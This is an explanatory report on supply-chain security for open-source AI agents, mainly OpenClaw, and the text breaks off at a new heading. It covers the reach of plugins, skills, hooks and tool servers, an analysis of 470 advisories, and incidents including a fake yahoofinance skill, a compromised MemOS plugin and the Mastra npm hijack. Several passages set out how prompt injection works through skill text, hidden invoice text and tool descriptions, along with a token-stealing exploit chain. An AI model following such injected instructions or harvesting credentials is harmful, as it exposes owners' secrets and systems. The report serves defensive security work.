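# Supply-chain security of open-source AI agent software

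## What open-source agent software consists of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. In an open-source agent, anyone may read that software, change it and offer the changes back to the project. Few such agents are written by a single team. A typical one consists of a core program, the packages it needs to run, and third-party add-ons that the user installs. Supply-chain security means keeping malicious code out of all these parts on their way from the developers to the machine that runs them.

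OpenClaw, which has this structure, is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives the original name as Clawdbot, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an earlier name in the history of the project's README file, which was Warelay, for "WhatsApp Relay", on November 24. In January 2026, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot, and a few days later OpenClaw. By then, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the new name, it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. Suwansathit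 and colleagues put the count above 200,000 stars within weeks of the renaming. A star is a bookmark, so these figures are better evidence of attention than of use. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project and released version 2.0 in August 2026.

### One request, from message to action

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent sends it a WhatsApp message asking for the total of an invoice saved as a PDF file.

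The message arrives at OpenClaw's core, called the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as one long-running program per machine that holds the connections to every messaging service. Code for WhatsApp checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and puts it in a queue. The Gateway handles one run at a time per conversation, so two requests cannot interfere with each other.

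The core then assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read. The model has no access to past messages or available tools unless the software includes them. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the instructions at the start of the context combine a base prompt from the developers, a list of installed skills, and the contents of certain files in which the owner keeps preferences, notes and permanent instructions. The context also includes the conversation so far. It therefore combines, in a single text, writing from the OpenClaw developers, the owner, whoever wrote the installed skills, and anyone whose email or document the agent has read during the conversation.

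The core sends this text to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model then returns either a reply in words or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. For the invoice, the model might first return a tool call to read a PDF skill's instructions, and then another to run the skill's script.

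Before running anything, OpenClaw checks that the inputs fit the tool's schema, a formal description of the fields and types the tool accepts. This checks only the form of the inputs, so a command that deletes a folder can pass as easily as one that lists the folder's contents. Simple operations such as reading a file run inside the core's own process. Shell commands go to a separate process on the owner's machine, which checks them against a list of allowed commands and the approval settings. If the owner has set up a sandbox, the command runs inside a container. Otherwise, it runs directly on the host with full access to files and processes, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe. In May 2026, the default for a single trusted user let commands run on the host without any approval prompt. The OpenClaw developers called that default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

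The command's output goes back into the context, and the core calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The Gateway then sends the answer to WhatsApp and keeps a transcript on disk. The operating system gives each command the permissions of the account that runs the agent, which on a personal computer is often the owner's own account.

### The parts that other people write

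The PDF skill in this example is an extension, the general word for any add-on to the core. A skill is a folder that contains written instructions for the model, in a file called SKILL.md, and often some scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample with a short header that gives the skill's name, pdf-processing, and describes when to use it. Below the header, instructions in plain English tell the agent to run a bundled script, extract.py, whenever the user wants a PDF processed, and to download the PDF first if it is on the network.

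Skills load in stages to save space in the context. At startup, the model receives only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, then any other files the instructions mention. When the agent runs a script such as extract.py, only the printed output enters the context, not the source code, so the context has no record of anything else the script did.

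The word "plugin" has two meanings, with different consequences for security. A native OpenClaw plugin, such as the one for the chat service Discord, is a code module that the Gateway loads into its own process, where it shares the core's memory and rights. A plugin can also be a package of smaller add-ons. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes a bundle of skills, commands, sub-agents and connectors to outside tools. OpenClaw also accepts such bundles and maps their contents onto its own features.

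A hook is code or a command that runs automatically when a set event occurs, without the model choosing it or the user asking for it each time. OpenClaw's *Bundled hooks* lists session-memory, which saves up to fifteen recent messages to a file when the owner starts a new conversation. Another, boot-md, has the agent carry out the instructions in BOOT.md whenever the Gateway starts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command hook receives a description of the event as input.

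A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024. A server for a company's sales database might offer a single tool named "query", with a one-sentence description of what it does and a schema for its input. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that such a server can do harm in two ways. The model reads the tool's description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer it. The server's code can also have the same flaws as any other software.

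All of these have dependencies, the packages that a program needs to work. OpenClaw's Gateway connects to WhatsApp through the package Baileys and to Telegram through grammY. Packages like these generally need other packages, called transitive dependencies, which the agent's owner never chose and has probably never heard of.

Packages and extensions mostly come from registries, public services that store them and supply them on request. JavaScript packages come from npm and Python packages from PyPI. OpenClaw has its own registry, ClawHub, and a single command, documented in OpenClaw's *Skills*, copies a skill from there into the agent's workspace. The same command can fetch a skill from a Git repository without a registry. OpenClaw's security notes advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them, which leaves the checking to the person who installs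 them.

Li and colleagues trace the move of language model extensions onto the user's machine through three designs. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations listed in a formal manifest, and had to be reviewed. Few people wrote or used them, partly because writing one took programming skill. MCP servers may run locally with the user's access and do not have to be reviewed, although their tools still have typed inputs. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, replaced the typed interface with prose, so anyone who can write instructions can publish one. Several dozen agent products now accept the format. Each new design was easier to write for but removed some of the limits that had protected the user.

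### How a change gets into the software

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers through a fairly standard procedure. Suppose an OpenClaw user finds a bug in how the software handles WhatsApp attachments. The user copies the project's repository, fixes the bug in the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the fix into the original. Anyone can see the proposed change line by line. An automated build service, usually called CI for "continuous integration", compiles the code and runs the tests. A maintainer, someone with the right to alter the original repository, reads the change and merges or rejects it. From time to time, the maintainers issue a release by assigning a version number, building a package from the current code and publishing the package to a registry.

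Most users install the package and never look at the repository. Anyone who can merge a change, tamper with the build or publish under the project's name can therefore put code on users' machines. Of these three routes, only merging leaves a change in the repository for others to read.

Each dependency has its own repository, maintainers and releases. A skill's author can publish it directly on ClawHub, without a pull request to OpenClaw. An owner's reasons for trusting the OpenClaw maintainers, even if good, are therefore not evidence about the author of a PDF skill.

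### Supply-chain attacks, ordinary vulnerabilities and prompt injection

Agent security involves three problems that people often confuse. In a supply-chain attack, the component that the user installs is malicious, either because its author meant harm or because an attacker took control of it before delivery. An ordinary vulnerability is an exploitable mistake in a component whose author meant well. Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text during its work and the model treats it as an instruction.

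The last of these has no good counterpart in older software. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a form could become part of a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the typed values through separate channels, so the database never interprets a value as a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no such separation. The model receives the skill author's instructions and the material the agent processes as the same kind of text, so the software has no basis for acting on one but not the other.

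A single skill can have all three problems, as some invented faults in pdf-processing show. If someone steals the author's account and adds lines to extract.py that send the owner's passwords to a server, that is a supply-chain attack. If instead the honest author wrote a script that passes file names to the shell unchecked, the script has an ordinary vulnerability, because a stranger could send a PDF whose name contains a command and the shell would run it. Even if the script is flawless, an invoice could contain white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the owner's mail. The script would extract that text along with the tables, and the model might follow it.

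The categories also overlap. An attacker can put the hostile instruction in SKILL.md instead of changing the scripts, so that the prompt injection is also a supply-chain attack. A scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss it. A filter can't just look for instructions where data should be, because a SKILL.md file is supposed to contain instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues report one malicious skill that delivered a two-stage dropper, a small program that fetches the real malware, through the model's context. They say it never passed through the part of OpenClaw that filters commands.

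Vulnerabilities, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection require different remedies, which can conflict. Installing the newest version is the usual fix for a vulnerability, but it can also bring in malicious code from a supply-chain attack. No update so far fixes prompt injection. In his renaming post, as quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), Steinberger called it "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" and recommended strong models and careful configuration.

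Published security advisories don't reliably show how common each problem is. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026 by the part of the system affected. Five parts of the core machinery (the Gateway's connections, the messaging channels, the command filter, tool dispatch and the container boundary) account for 425 of them, the distribution of plugins and skills for 28, and the model's context for 11. These counts are good evidence that the core has had many ordinary vulnerabilities, but poor evidence of how common malicious extensions and prompt injection are. Advisories exist mainly to record flaws in a project's own code, and a malicious third-party skill is not a flaw in OpenClaw's code. The developers also usually close prompt injection reports without action unless the reporter shows that the injection broke through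 an access control, policy or sandbox.

### How agents differ from other software that uses packages

Any program built from packages can suffer a supply-chain attack, and a malicious package in a photo editor can also search the disk for passwords. An agent makes the attack more rewarding and harder to spot. It gathers many credentials in one place. The credential map in OpenClaw's security guidance lists WhatsApp login data, tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, and keys for the model providers, much of it in one folder that also holds transcripts of past conversations. Some of what the owner installs is prose that works like code, which the usual code-checking tools were not designed to assess. The agent can also install things itself. A feature called Skill Workshop lets an OpenClaw agent write and update its own skills. Each change takes effect at once, though the software announces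 it and keeps the previous version. An agent with shell access can run the same installation commands as its owner, and it may do so by following instructions in a skill or a web page, without any person having decided to install anything.

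## Finding out what an extension can reach

An owner who is considering an extension should first work out what it could do if its author, or someone who had taken over the author's account, meant harm. The more the extension can reach, the more careful the later checks need to be. A careless review may expose a single folder if that is all the extension can read, but an extension that can read every credential on the machine needs a review that misses nothing, repeated at each update.

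What an extension can reach depends on where it runs, which account it runs under, and whether other software checks its requests. Its purpose matters little, so a weather plugin and a password manager plugin can read the same files if both run inside the core.

### Native plugins

A native plugin runs inside the Gateway's process, and operating systems isolate memory only between processes. The plugin's code can therefore read what the Gateway holds in memory, such as messages on their way to the model and the tokens for WhatsApp or Slack. It can also read the process's environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, where many people keep API keys. Outside the process, the plugin has the rights of the account that runs the Gateway, so it can open that account's files, start programs and connect to servers.

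OSV's *MAL-2026-4445* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes an OpenClaw memory plugin that read the login token of Claude Code, a separate program, from Claude Code's settings folder. The plugin also replaced the function that the whole process uses for network requests, which would put the plugin's code in the path of requests from the core. OSV withdrew the entry six days after publishing it, so it is not evidence that the plugin was malicious, but any native plugin could do the same things.

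Memory plugins use much of this access for their ordinary work. According to ClawHub's security audit of one such plugin, it adds stored memories to the context before each turn, saves the conversation afterwards, and can automatically pick up model API keys from the environment. OpenClaw's audit *ClawXMemory* describes a plugin that stores full conversations and appears to use credentials from the environment without clearly declaring it. A November 9, 2026 scan of that plugin's dependencies found no reachable vulnerabilities. Such a scan looks for known flaws, so it would not flag the storing of conversations, which is a memory plugin's intended function.

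OpenClaw has settings that apply to plugins, but none of them confines a plugin's code once it has loaded. The owner can list the plugins that may load. Tool policy controls which of a plugin's tools the model may call, but not what the plugin's code does by itself. The tool sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container, but the Gateway and its plugins stay on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, only the owner can use the built-in tool that reads the Gateway's configuration, because the configuration can expose secrets. That rule restricts the model but not a native plugin, which already runs inside the program that uses the configuration.

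An extension can sometimes reach other machines. An owner may pair a Mac with the Gateway so that the agent can run commands on it, which the developers themselves call remote code execution. Pairing establishes trust in the connection, but commands don't need individual approval unless the Mac's own settings require it. A plugin inside the Gateway is on the trusted side of this connection, so a list of what it can reach should include every paired Mac.

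### Skills

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub's skills as packages with broad local system access. A skill's instructions and scripts each provide part of that access, in different ways.

A skill's instructions enter the model's context alongside the conversation. They can direct the model to do anything the agent's tools allow, which in OpenClaw extends well beyond the current chat. By default, an agent's session tools cover every session on the Gateway, including those of other agents and other users. Its message tool can send to other conversations and other messaging services. A skill that the owner uses in a private web chat could therefore have the model look up an old Slack session and post part of it to Discord, if the agent has both tools and the model follows the instructions.

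A script runs as a separate process when the model calls the shell tool. The script receives the conversation only if the model passes it on, but it can open the transcripts because OpenClaw stores them in files that any process with disk access can read.

A skill works through the agent's tools, so it is subject to the checks on those tools, including the command filter, approval prompts and the sandbox if the owner has turned them on. An agent without a shell tool cannot run the skill's script. What a skill can reach also depends on the program that loads it. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local rights in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation modes too. They add that the format does not require a binding declaration of the files and servers a skill needs. Without one, neither the user nor an auditing tool can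 determine whether a given sandbox is tight enough.

User approval doesn't limit a skill much either. Li and colleagues recount that security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware in December 2025. After a single approval from the user, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. Approval can also remain in effect after a skill's text changes. OpenClaw monitors its skill folders and loads a changed SKILL.md at the agent's next turn, so anyone who can write to such a folder can give the agent new instructions mid-conversation. The developers advise owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

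### Hooks

OpenClaw's Gateway loads a hook as a code module, which gives it about the same reach as a native plugin. The bundled session-memory hook already needs access to the conversation. In Claude Code, a command hook runs as a separate process and cannot read the core's memory. It receives a description of its event, but it can also read any file that the user's account can read, and it can start programs.

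The main check on a hook is the owner's decision to enable it. The model makes no tool call when a hook runs, so there is no command for the filter to examine and no natural moment for an approval prompt.

A plugin can register its own hooks, so owners may also have hooks they never installed separately. In a review of one memory plugin, ClawHub suggested searching the compiled files for calls that change the configuration, register hooks or start other processes.

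### Tool servers

A tool server is a separate program, so it cannot read the core's memory. What else it can reach depends on whose machine it runs on.

A local MCP server usually runs under the owner's account, so it can open that account's files, including transcripts, and start other programs. MCP defines the messages between the agent and the server but does not restrict what else the server does on the machine.

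A remote server receives only what the agent sends it and any credentials the owner has supplied for the service. It can still try to obtain local files through the model, because its tool descriptions and results enter the model's context. For example, a malicious version of the sales-database server could describe its single tool, "query", as needing the contents of a certain settings file as an input. If the model complied, it would read the file with a different tool and send the contents to the server. The schema would not prevent this, because the contents of a settings file are valid text. A confirmation prompt might, if the user noticed what the input contained. Li and colleagues note that MCP clients may require such a prompt for each action.

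### The four types side by side

The table assumes that everything on the owner's machine runs under one account, and that there is no sandbox unless a cell mentions one.

| Extension | Where it runs | What it can read | What it can start | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native OpenClaw plugin | Inside the Gateway's process | The Gateway's memory and environment, all conversations, the account's files | Any program that the account may run; commands on paired Macs | The owner's list of permitted plugins, before loading; a paired Mac's own approval settings |
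| Skill: instructions | In the model's context | The current conversation and whatever the agent's tools can fetch | Any tool that the agent has | Tool policy, command filter and approvals, as the owner has set them |
| Skill: script | In a separate process, on the host or in a sandbox | The account's files, including transcripts; text that the model passes to it | Any program that the account may run | Command filter and approvals at launch; afterwards only a sandbox |
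| OpenClaw hook | Inside the Gateway's process | Much the same as a native plugin | Much the same as a native plugin | The owner's decision to enable it |
| Claude Code command hook | In a separate process | The event description and the account's files | Any program that the account may run | The owner's decision to enable it |
| Local tool server | In a separate process | Inputs from the model, credentials in its settings, the account's files | Any program that the account may run | Input schema and possible confirmation for tool calls; nothing for its other actions |
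| Remote tool server | On another party's machine | Inputs from the model and credentials that the owner supplies | Nothing directly; it can try to steer the model towards other tools | Input schema and possible confirmation for tool calls |

One type of extension can also install another. Snyk's *openclaw-memx-memory-plugin* (2026), a software security company's audit, describes a skill whose instructions fetch a plugin from GitHub, install it, and switch on a setting that lets the plugin alter prompts. An owner who had treated this skill as a text file with modest reach would end up with code inside the Gateway. Ordinary packages can install extensions too. Endor Labs, another security company, found npm packages that installed a rogue tool server in Claude Code, Cursor and other coding assistants and then used prompt injection against them. A sensible estimate of an extension's reach therefore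 includes the reach of anything it can install.

### OpenClaw's trust model

The OpenClaw developers accept the broad reach of native plugins as part of the design. They do not sandbox these plugins, and they tell owners to treat plugin code as trusted. Plugins therefore belong to the trusted base, the components that must behave well for all the other protections to work. A plugin that reads a token or runs a command has not crossed any security boundary that OpenClaw promises to defend.

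GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an advisory of March 3, applies this position to a function that plugins use to run system commands. Like other vulnerability records, it gives a severity score (5.3 out of 10) and the first unaffected version of OpenClaw. Its text, however, describes a "trust-boundary clarification". Plugins are trusted code, and running commands is part of what they are trusted to do. A count of OpenClaw advisories would therefore include this one along with those for real mistakes.

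OpenClaw's developers have this policy because they assume that each Gateway has one trusted operator, the person who controls the installation and usually owns it. They do not claim to protect people who share a Gateway but distrust each other. They advise such people to run separate Gateways with separate credentials, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate machines. On this view, a plugin that the operator installed acts with the operator's authority and can do nothing that the operator couldn't do by hand.

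A good technical argument supports the same position. A permission check inside the Gateway would share memory with the plugin it was meant to restrain, so hostile code could alter or bypass it. Advertising such a check as a boundary would mislead owners, while saying that no boundary exists at least informs them of the risk.

The assumption of one operator is less convincing for plugin authors, because it covers only the people who give the agent orders. The developers advise treating anyone who can modify the Gateway's configuration folder as a trusted operator. A native plugin can write to that folder, so its author has an operator's powers, although the owner has probably never met the author and has at most examined one version of the code.

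Under the policy, if someone shows that a plugin does harm, the developers still have no flaw in OpenClaw to fix. The owner has to keep the harmful code from loading or run the whole Gateway somewhere with little to steal.

### What 470 advisories cover

The study of 470 advisories by Suwansathit and colleagues is the broadest evidence on where OpenClaw's boundaries have failed. They sorted the flaws among ten parts of the system, divided an attack into six stages, from first access to final damage, and mapped each part to the stages at which an attacker could use it. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause.

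The Gateway's connections account for 121 advisories (25.7% of the total), the messaging channels for 119 (25.3%), the command filter for 77 (16.4%), tool dispatch for 69 (14.7%) and the container boundary for 39 (8.3%). Plugin and skill distribution accounts for 28 (6.0%), and the model's context for 11 (2.3%). The remaining six concern the host operating system, the connection to model providers, and communication between agents.

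These shares partly reflect where researchers were looking. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, and 247 more by April 15 as other researchers joined. The command filter ranked first in an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories and third in the full set, even though its count rose from 46 to 77. Its lower rank therefore does not mean it became safer.

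The study's close readings are also based on that snapshot. It contains seven advisories on plugins and skills, which are an earlier count of the same category as the 28 and not additional to them. One of the seven, rated Critical, concerned plugin installation, where a crafted path could lead outside the intended folder. Another, rated High, concerned unsafe loading of hook modules. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute both to OpenClaw taking third-party content into its trusted environment without checking its integrity or origin.

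### The objection that the checks are scattered

Suwansathit and colleagues mainly criticize OpenClaw's design, arguing that it decides whom to trust separately in each layer, and often at each function call, when it should have a common policy. Fixing a flaw in one place therefore leaves combinations of flaws open elsewhere.

The best example is a chain of three flaws. A tool call could specify an address for the Gateway's client to connect to, and the code didn't check it. The client sent its authentication token when it connected, so an attacker who could influence the address could capture the token. With the token, the attacker could connect as an operator, change the stored list of approved commands, and then run a command of their choice on the host. Each flaw came from an assumption that was reasonable by itself. The programmers assumed that the address came from a trusted caller,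 that tools would use only safe addresses, and that anyone entitled to run commands was also entitled to change the rules for running them. The developers fixed all three flaws.

The developers draw one trust boundary around the whole installation, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, find trust boundaries at five components inside it: the gateway, the agent runtime, the tools, the skill mechanism and the stored sessions. They include stored sessions because text that enters one conversation may persist and influence later ones, possibly with other users or on other channels.

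The critics have the better case on skills and tool calls, because these requests pass through OpenClaw's code before anything happens, and a common policy could stop some of them. It would do much less about native plugins. Putting the checks in one module would not help while that module shared a process with the plugins it was checking. The plugins would have to run in their own processes, which is a larger change than the study recommends for any single layer.

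### The fake yahoofinance skill

OpenClaw assumes that an installed skill represents its owner's wishes. A skill called yahoofinance, which a user published on ClawHub, shows how this can go wrong. It was presented as a tool for stock data but, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, had no financial functions. Its SKILL.md said that nothing would work without a "prerequisite", a utility with a name resembling OpenClaw's own. It told Windows users to download and run an archive, and Mac users to visit a web page and run the command they found there. Both routes led to malware on other sites, so a scanner that searched the skill's files for harmful code would have found only installation notes.

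The attack needed no software flaw. OpenClaw put the stranger's text into the context with the same standing as the owner's instructions, and the model could not tell that someone else had written it. The model then passed the installation notes on to the owner. The owner, who trusted the agent, was supposed to run the harmful program by hand, outside OpenClaw, where its command filter and sandbox had no effect. The study traces this mechanism in detail but does not establish how many people followed the instructions.

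OpenClaw's developers did start to record where text comes from in a related case, when one agent session sends a prompt to another. The receiving session used to store the prompt exactly like a message from the user. After a security report, the developers added a label that distinguishes outside users, other sessions and the system, along with a short note for the model. Suwansathit and colleagues found no such distinction for skill text. A similar label on skill text would give the model a reason to be cautious but could not force it to be, and a skill's instructions are useless if the model disregards them.

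### The MemOS plugin

MemTensor's MemOS is an open-source memory framework for language models and agents. Its OpenClaw plugin looks up related memories before the agent processes a prompt and stores new ones after the run. The framework has about 11,500 GitHub stars, according to a Taiwanese news report, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026).

On September 23, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of this plugin on npm and of a related Python package, MemoryOS, on PyPI. Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware, published a first-hand analysis that day, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026). It found that both packages installed programs that sent developers' secrets to the attacker. The malicious plugin versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, with clean versions in between.

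StepSecurity, another security company, worked out what happened inside the agent, and The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) quotes its findings. The plugin started a hidden program whenever the Gateway started and at every memory recall. Each time, it passed the program the Gateway process's environment. During a recall, it also passed the text of the user's prompt.

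The attacker's code entered the Gateway from the registry when somebody installed or updated the plugin, and no boundary inside OpenClaw restricted it after that. A memory plugin needs the user's prompt to find related memories, so its access to the prompt would not have looked suspicious. The plugin launched the hidden program itself, without a tool call from the model, so the command filter had nothing to check. The program then searched the home folder and process environments for secrets, with the permissions of the account that ran it. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists tokens for npm, PyPI, GitHub and GitLab, and keys for SSH and Amazon's cloud service, among the program's targets. The hidden program did not run during installation, so the npm option that blocks installation scripts gave no protection.

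StepSecurity's description establishes that the hidden program received the prompts, but what happened to them next is less certain. 林 treats the program's access to them as a leak of sensitive data, whereas The Hacker News lists only credentials as stolen. Owners of affected machines would be wise to assume that the prompts were stolen too.

The case also exposes a gap in how Suwansathit and colleagues classified attacks five months earlier. Their chart marks plugin and skill distribution as useful to an attacker for gaining access, manipulating the context and causing final damage, but leaves execution and credential theft blank. That fits a skill such as yahoofinance, which worked by persuasion, but the MemOS plugin executed code and collected credentials directly.

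The hidden program could also use stolen tokens to publish infected packages. Antipov reports that, as of September 28, investigators had confirmed no infected packages beyond MemTensor's two, and the malicious versions were gone from both registries. The attacker had obtained MemTensor's publishing tokens by adding code to its automated release process on GitHub. The code captured the tokens just before a release. 林 reports that the changes came through a maintainer's account, but it remained unconfirmed how the attacker gained the right to make them.

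## Controlling who can change and publish the code

The people who installed the MemOS plugin trusted MemTensor, but an attacker had altered the plugin's release process. Anyone judging a project therefore needs to know who besides its developers could change what users receive. Maintainers need to know this too, so they can decide which accounts and settings to protect.

### Who has power over the code

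Having many contributors is not a danger in itself because they can only propose changes, but it gives the maintainers more proposals to read.

Maintainers can merge changes, and some can also edit the repository's settings, including any rule that requires a second person's approval. An attacker who takes over an account that can edit settings can turn off this rule and then merge changes without approval.

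Build automation often holds publishing credentials that ordinary contributors don't have. Anyone who can edit its instructions or get it to run a program they choose can use those credentials too, as MemTensor's attacker did.

People with publishing rights can upload a package directly to the npm registry. npm does not require the package to match the public source code, so they can bypass every check on the repository. They are often the current maintainers, but they can also include people who left the project and kept their npm access.

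The maintainers of dependencies are usually the largest group of people who can change the code. A harmful release of a dependency can reach the users of every program that needs it.

### Making the list for OpenClaw

A review can start with the project's GitHub page, which shows its contributors and its open and merged pull requests. The number of contributors matters less than the number of accounts that have merged something recently, which an outsider can count because GitHub names the account behind each merge. It also matters how many of those merges were approved by someone other than the author. GitHub rulesets can require such approvals, and anyone who can read a public repository can view its rulesets.

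According to OpenClaw's *Plugin Ecosystem* notes for maintainers, the project publishes some official plugins separately from the core, mostly through npm. A list of who can publish OpenClaw's code therefore has to cover the core package and each of these plugins. For packages on npm, the command `npm owner ls <package-name>` prints the accounts with publishing rights.

Someone who could publish a harmful version of an official plugin might reach owners who never decided to update that plugin. When an installation's core version changes, OpenClaw forces the affected official plugins to the matching version, and an update also downloads any that are missing.

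According to the same notes, maintainers should use their own channel to discuss significant changes to installation and updating before merging them. This is a convention, so a hurried maintainer or someone who has stolen a maintainer's account could ignore it unless the repository's settings also block the merge.

The steps have to be repeated for each dependency. Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of packages, so it makes sense to begin with those that handle messages or credentials, such as Baileys and grammY.

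| Party | What it can do | Where to look | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Propose changes | The contributor list and pull requests | Anyone who opens a pull request |
| Maintainers | Merge changes; sometimes alter the merging rules | The account behind each merge; rulesets | Everyone with merge rights |
| Build automation | Build and publish packages | Workflow files in the repository | The core's release process and a shared workflow for plugins |
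| Holders of publishing rights | Upload packages directly | `npm owner ls`; the publisher of each past version | Accounts with rights to the core package or an official plugin |
| Maintainers of dependencies | Change code that the project includes | The lockfile, then the same steps for each package | The maintainers of Baileys, grammY and everything those packages need |

### The same mistake in many adapters

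Everyone on this list can do harm by accident as well as on purpose, and when many people write similar code separately, they may all make the same mistake. This is well documented in OpenClaw's messaging adapters, which connect the Gateway to Telegram, Slack and other services. In their February snapshot of 190 advisories, Suwansathit and colleagues counted 35 against adapters for 15 platforms. In 13 of the 35, the adapter made the same mistake of recognizing permitted senders by a name that people can change.

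Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit. When OpenClaw's adapter checked whether a user was permitted to give the agent orders, it accepted a match on either. If an owner permitted the user with the ID "alice", any other user of the same server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw. Telegram identifies accounts by number, but users can also register a username and later give it up. If an owner had permitted a friend's username and the friend then gave it up, the adapter would have let in whoever registered it next.

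The tests did not catch the mistake because they contained it too. One Telegram test checked that the adapter accepted a permitted sender by username, and it passed. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed its expected result.

The fixes mostly removed code. The Nextcloud Talk adapter's matching function no longer receives the display name, and any code that relies on a name match will fail to compile. For Telegram, the developers also had to write a repair tool that looks up the number behind each username in an owner's settings. Without it, the fix would have locked out people whom owners meant to admit.

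Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the errors to how the adapters were written. Each developer followed one platform's conventions, and there was no shared code for checking identity. Every affected platform documented which identifier was permanent, but each developer had to notice this and see why it mattered. They recommend a shared security interface that every new adapter must use, and argue that a single function for checking senders would have prevented all 13 errors.

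With such an interface, an adapter would pass the sender's permanent ID to the shared function, which would compare it with the owner's list. An author could not accidentally match on the display name, because the function would have no input for it. The interface has to be compulsory, since authors who didn't see the problem would have had no reason to choose an optional one. An author could still pass a username instead of the ID, but most of those errors would be caught by a required test for each platform, in which a stranger takes a permitted person's display name and tries to get in.

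The other 22 adapter advisories in the snapshot support the case for shared code. Ten concern adapters that did not properly verify that incoming requests came from the messaging platform. For Twilio, a phone and text messaging service, the documentation listed skipping this check as a "less secure" option. The other twelve concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed injected text to the agent. The study doesn't break down the 119 adapter advisories in its April count this way, so more cases of the naming error may have appeared since the snapshot.

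### How an attacker used Mastra's publishing rights

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents. On June 17, 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account, ehindero, to publish malicious versions of more than a hundred Mastra packages. Microsoft (2026) found that the account could publish everywhere in the @mastra scope, the prefix that the project's packages share. The affected packages had about 8 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*.

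The attacker left Mastra's source code unchanged. The malicious release of the main package differed from the previous one only in its version number and one added line, which listed a dependency called easy-day-js. This package imitated dayjs, a popular date library. The attacker had published a clean version of easy-day-js on June 16 and a malicious version about eighteen hours later, shortly before the Mastra releases. The added line named the clean version but also accepted newer compatible ones, so npm installed the malicious version.

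A script in easy-day-js ran during installation and downloaded a program that let the attacker run further commands on the machine. This happened even if developers never started Mastra or used it in their code. Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly aims to steal cryptocurrency.

Reviewers who read Mastra's repository would have found nothing wrong, because the added line existed only in the uploaded packages. Microsoft noticed the attack from the publisher's details. Every earlier version of the main package had come from Mastra's build workflow on GitHub, but someone had published version 1.13.1 by hand, from an account that used an anonymous email service. Anyone can make this comparison using npm's public records, though it is of little use for a project that regularly publishes by hand.

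Reported counts of the malicious packages vary. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted 116 published in 27 minutes, and SecurityWeek reported 141 in 45 minutes. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* compares the figures and notes that Mastra's incident report also gives 116. Mastra counted what the attacker published with one stolen token, while outside researchers counted packages they found in the registry at different times.

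The reports also differ on who owned the ehindero account. *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* (Corneci, 2026) describes a former contributor whose access Mastra had never revoked, based on the account's history of a few releases in late 2024 and early 2025 and then nothing. According to Penligent, Mastra's incident report describes a current employee who received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account and clicked a suspicious link during a call. Mastra's version is more likely to be right, since Mastra is in a better position to know whom it employs. Either way, the owner did not need standing permission to publish every package, because Mastra's workflow handled ordinary releases and the owner had published nothing for over a year.

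Mastra also required two-factor authentication, in which a maintainer confirms their identity with a phone or security key as well as a password. However, the packages' settings also accepted publishing tokens, which let a program publish without that step, so the attacker needed only the token. Mastra has since blocked publishing this way for all its packages.

A similar campaign targeted the maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and other widely used packages. One targeted maintainer recalls in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland that the contact seemed too professional and too urgent, and that the "review software" came as a direct download link.

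### Agents that read public issues during a build

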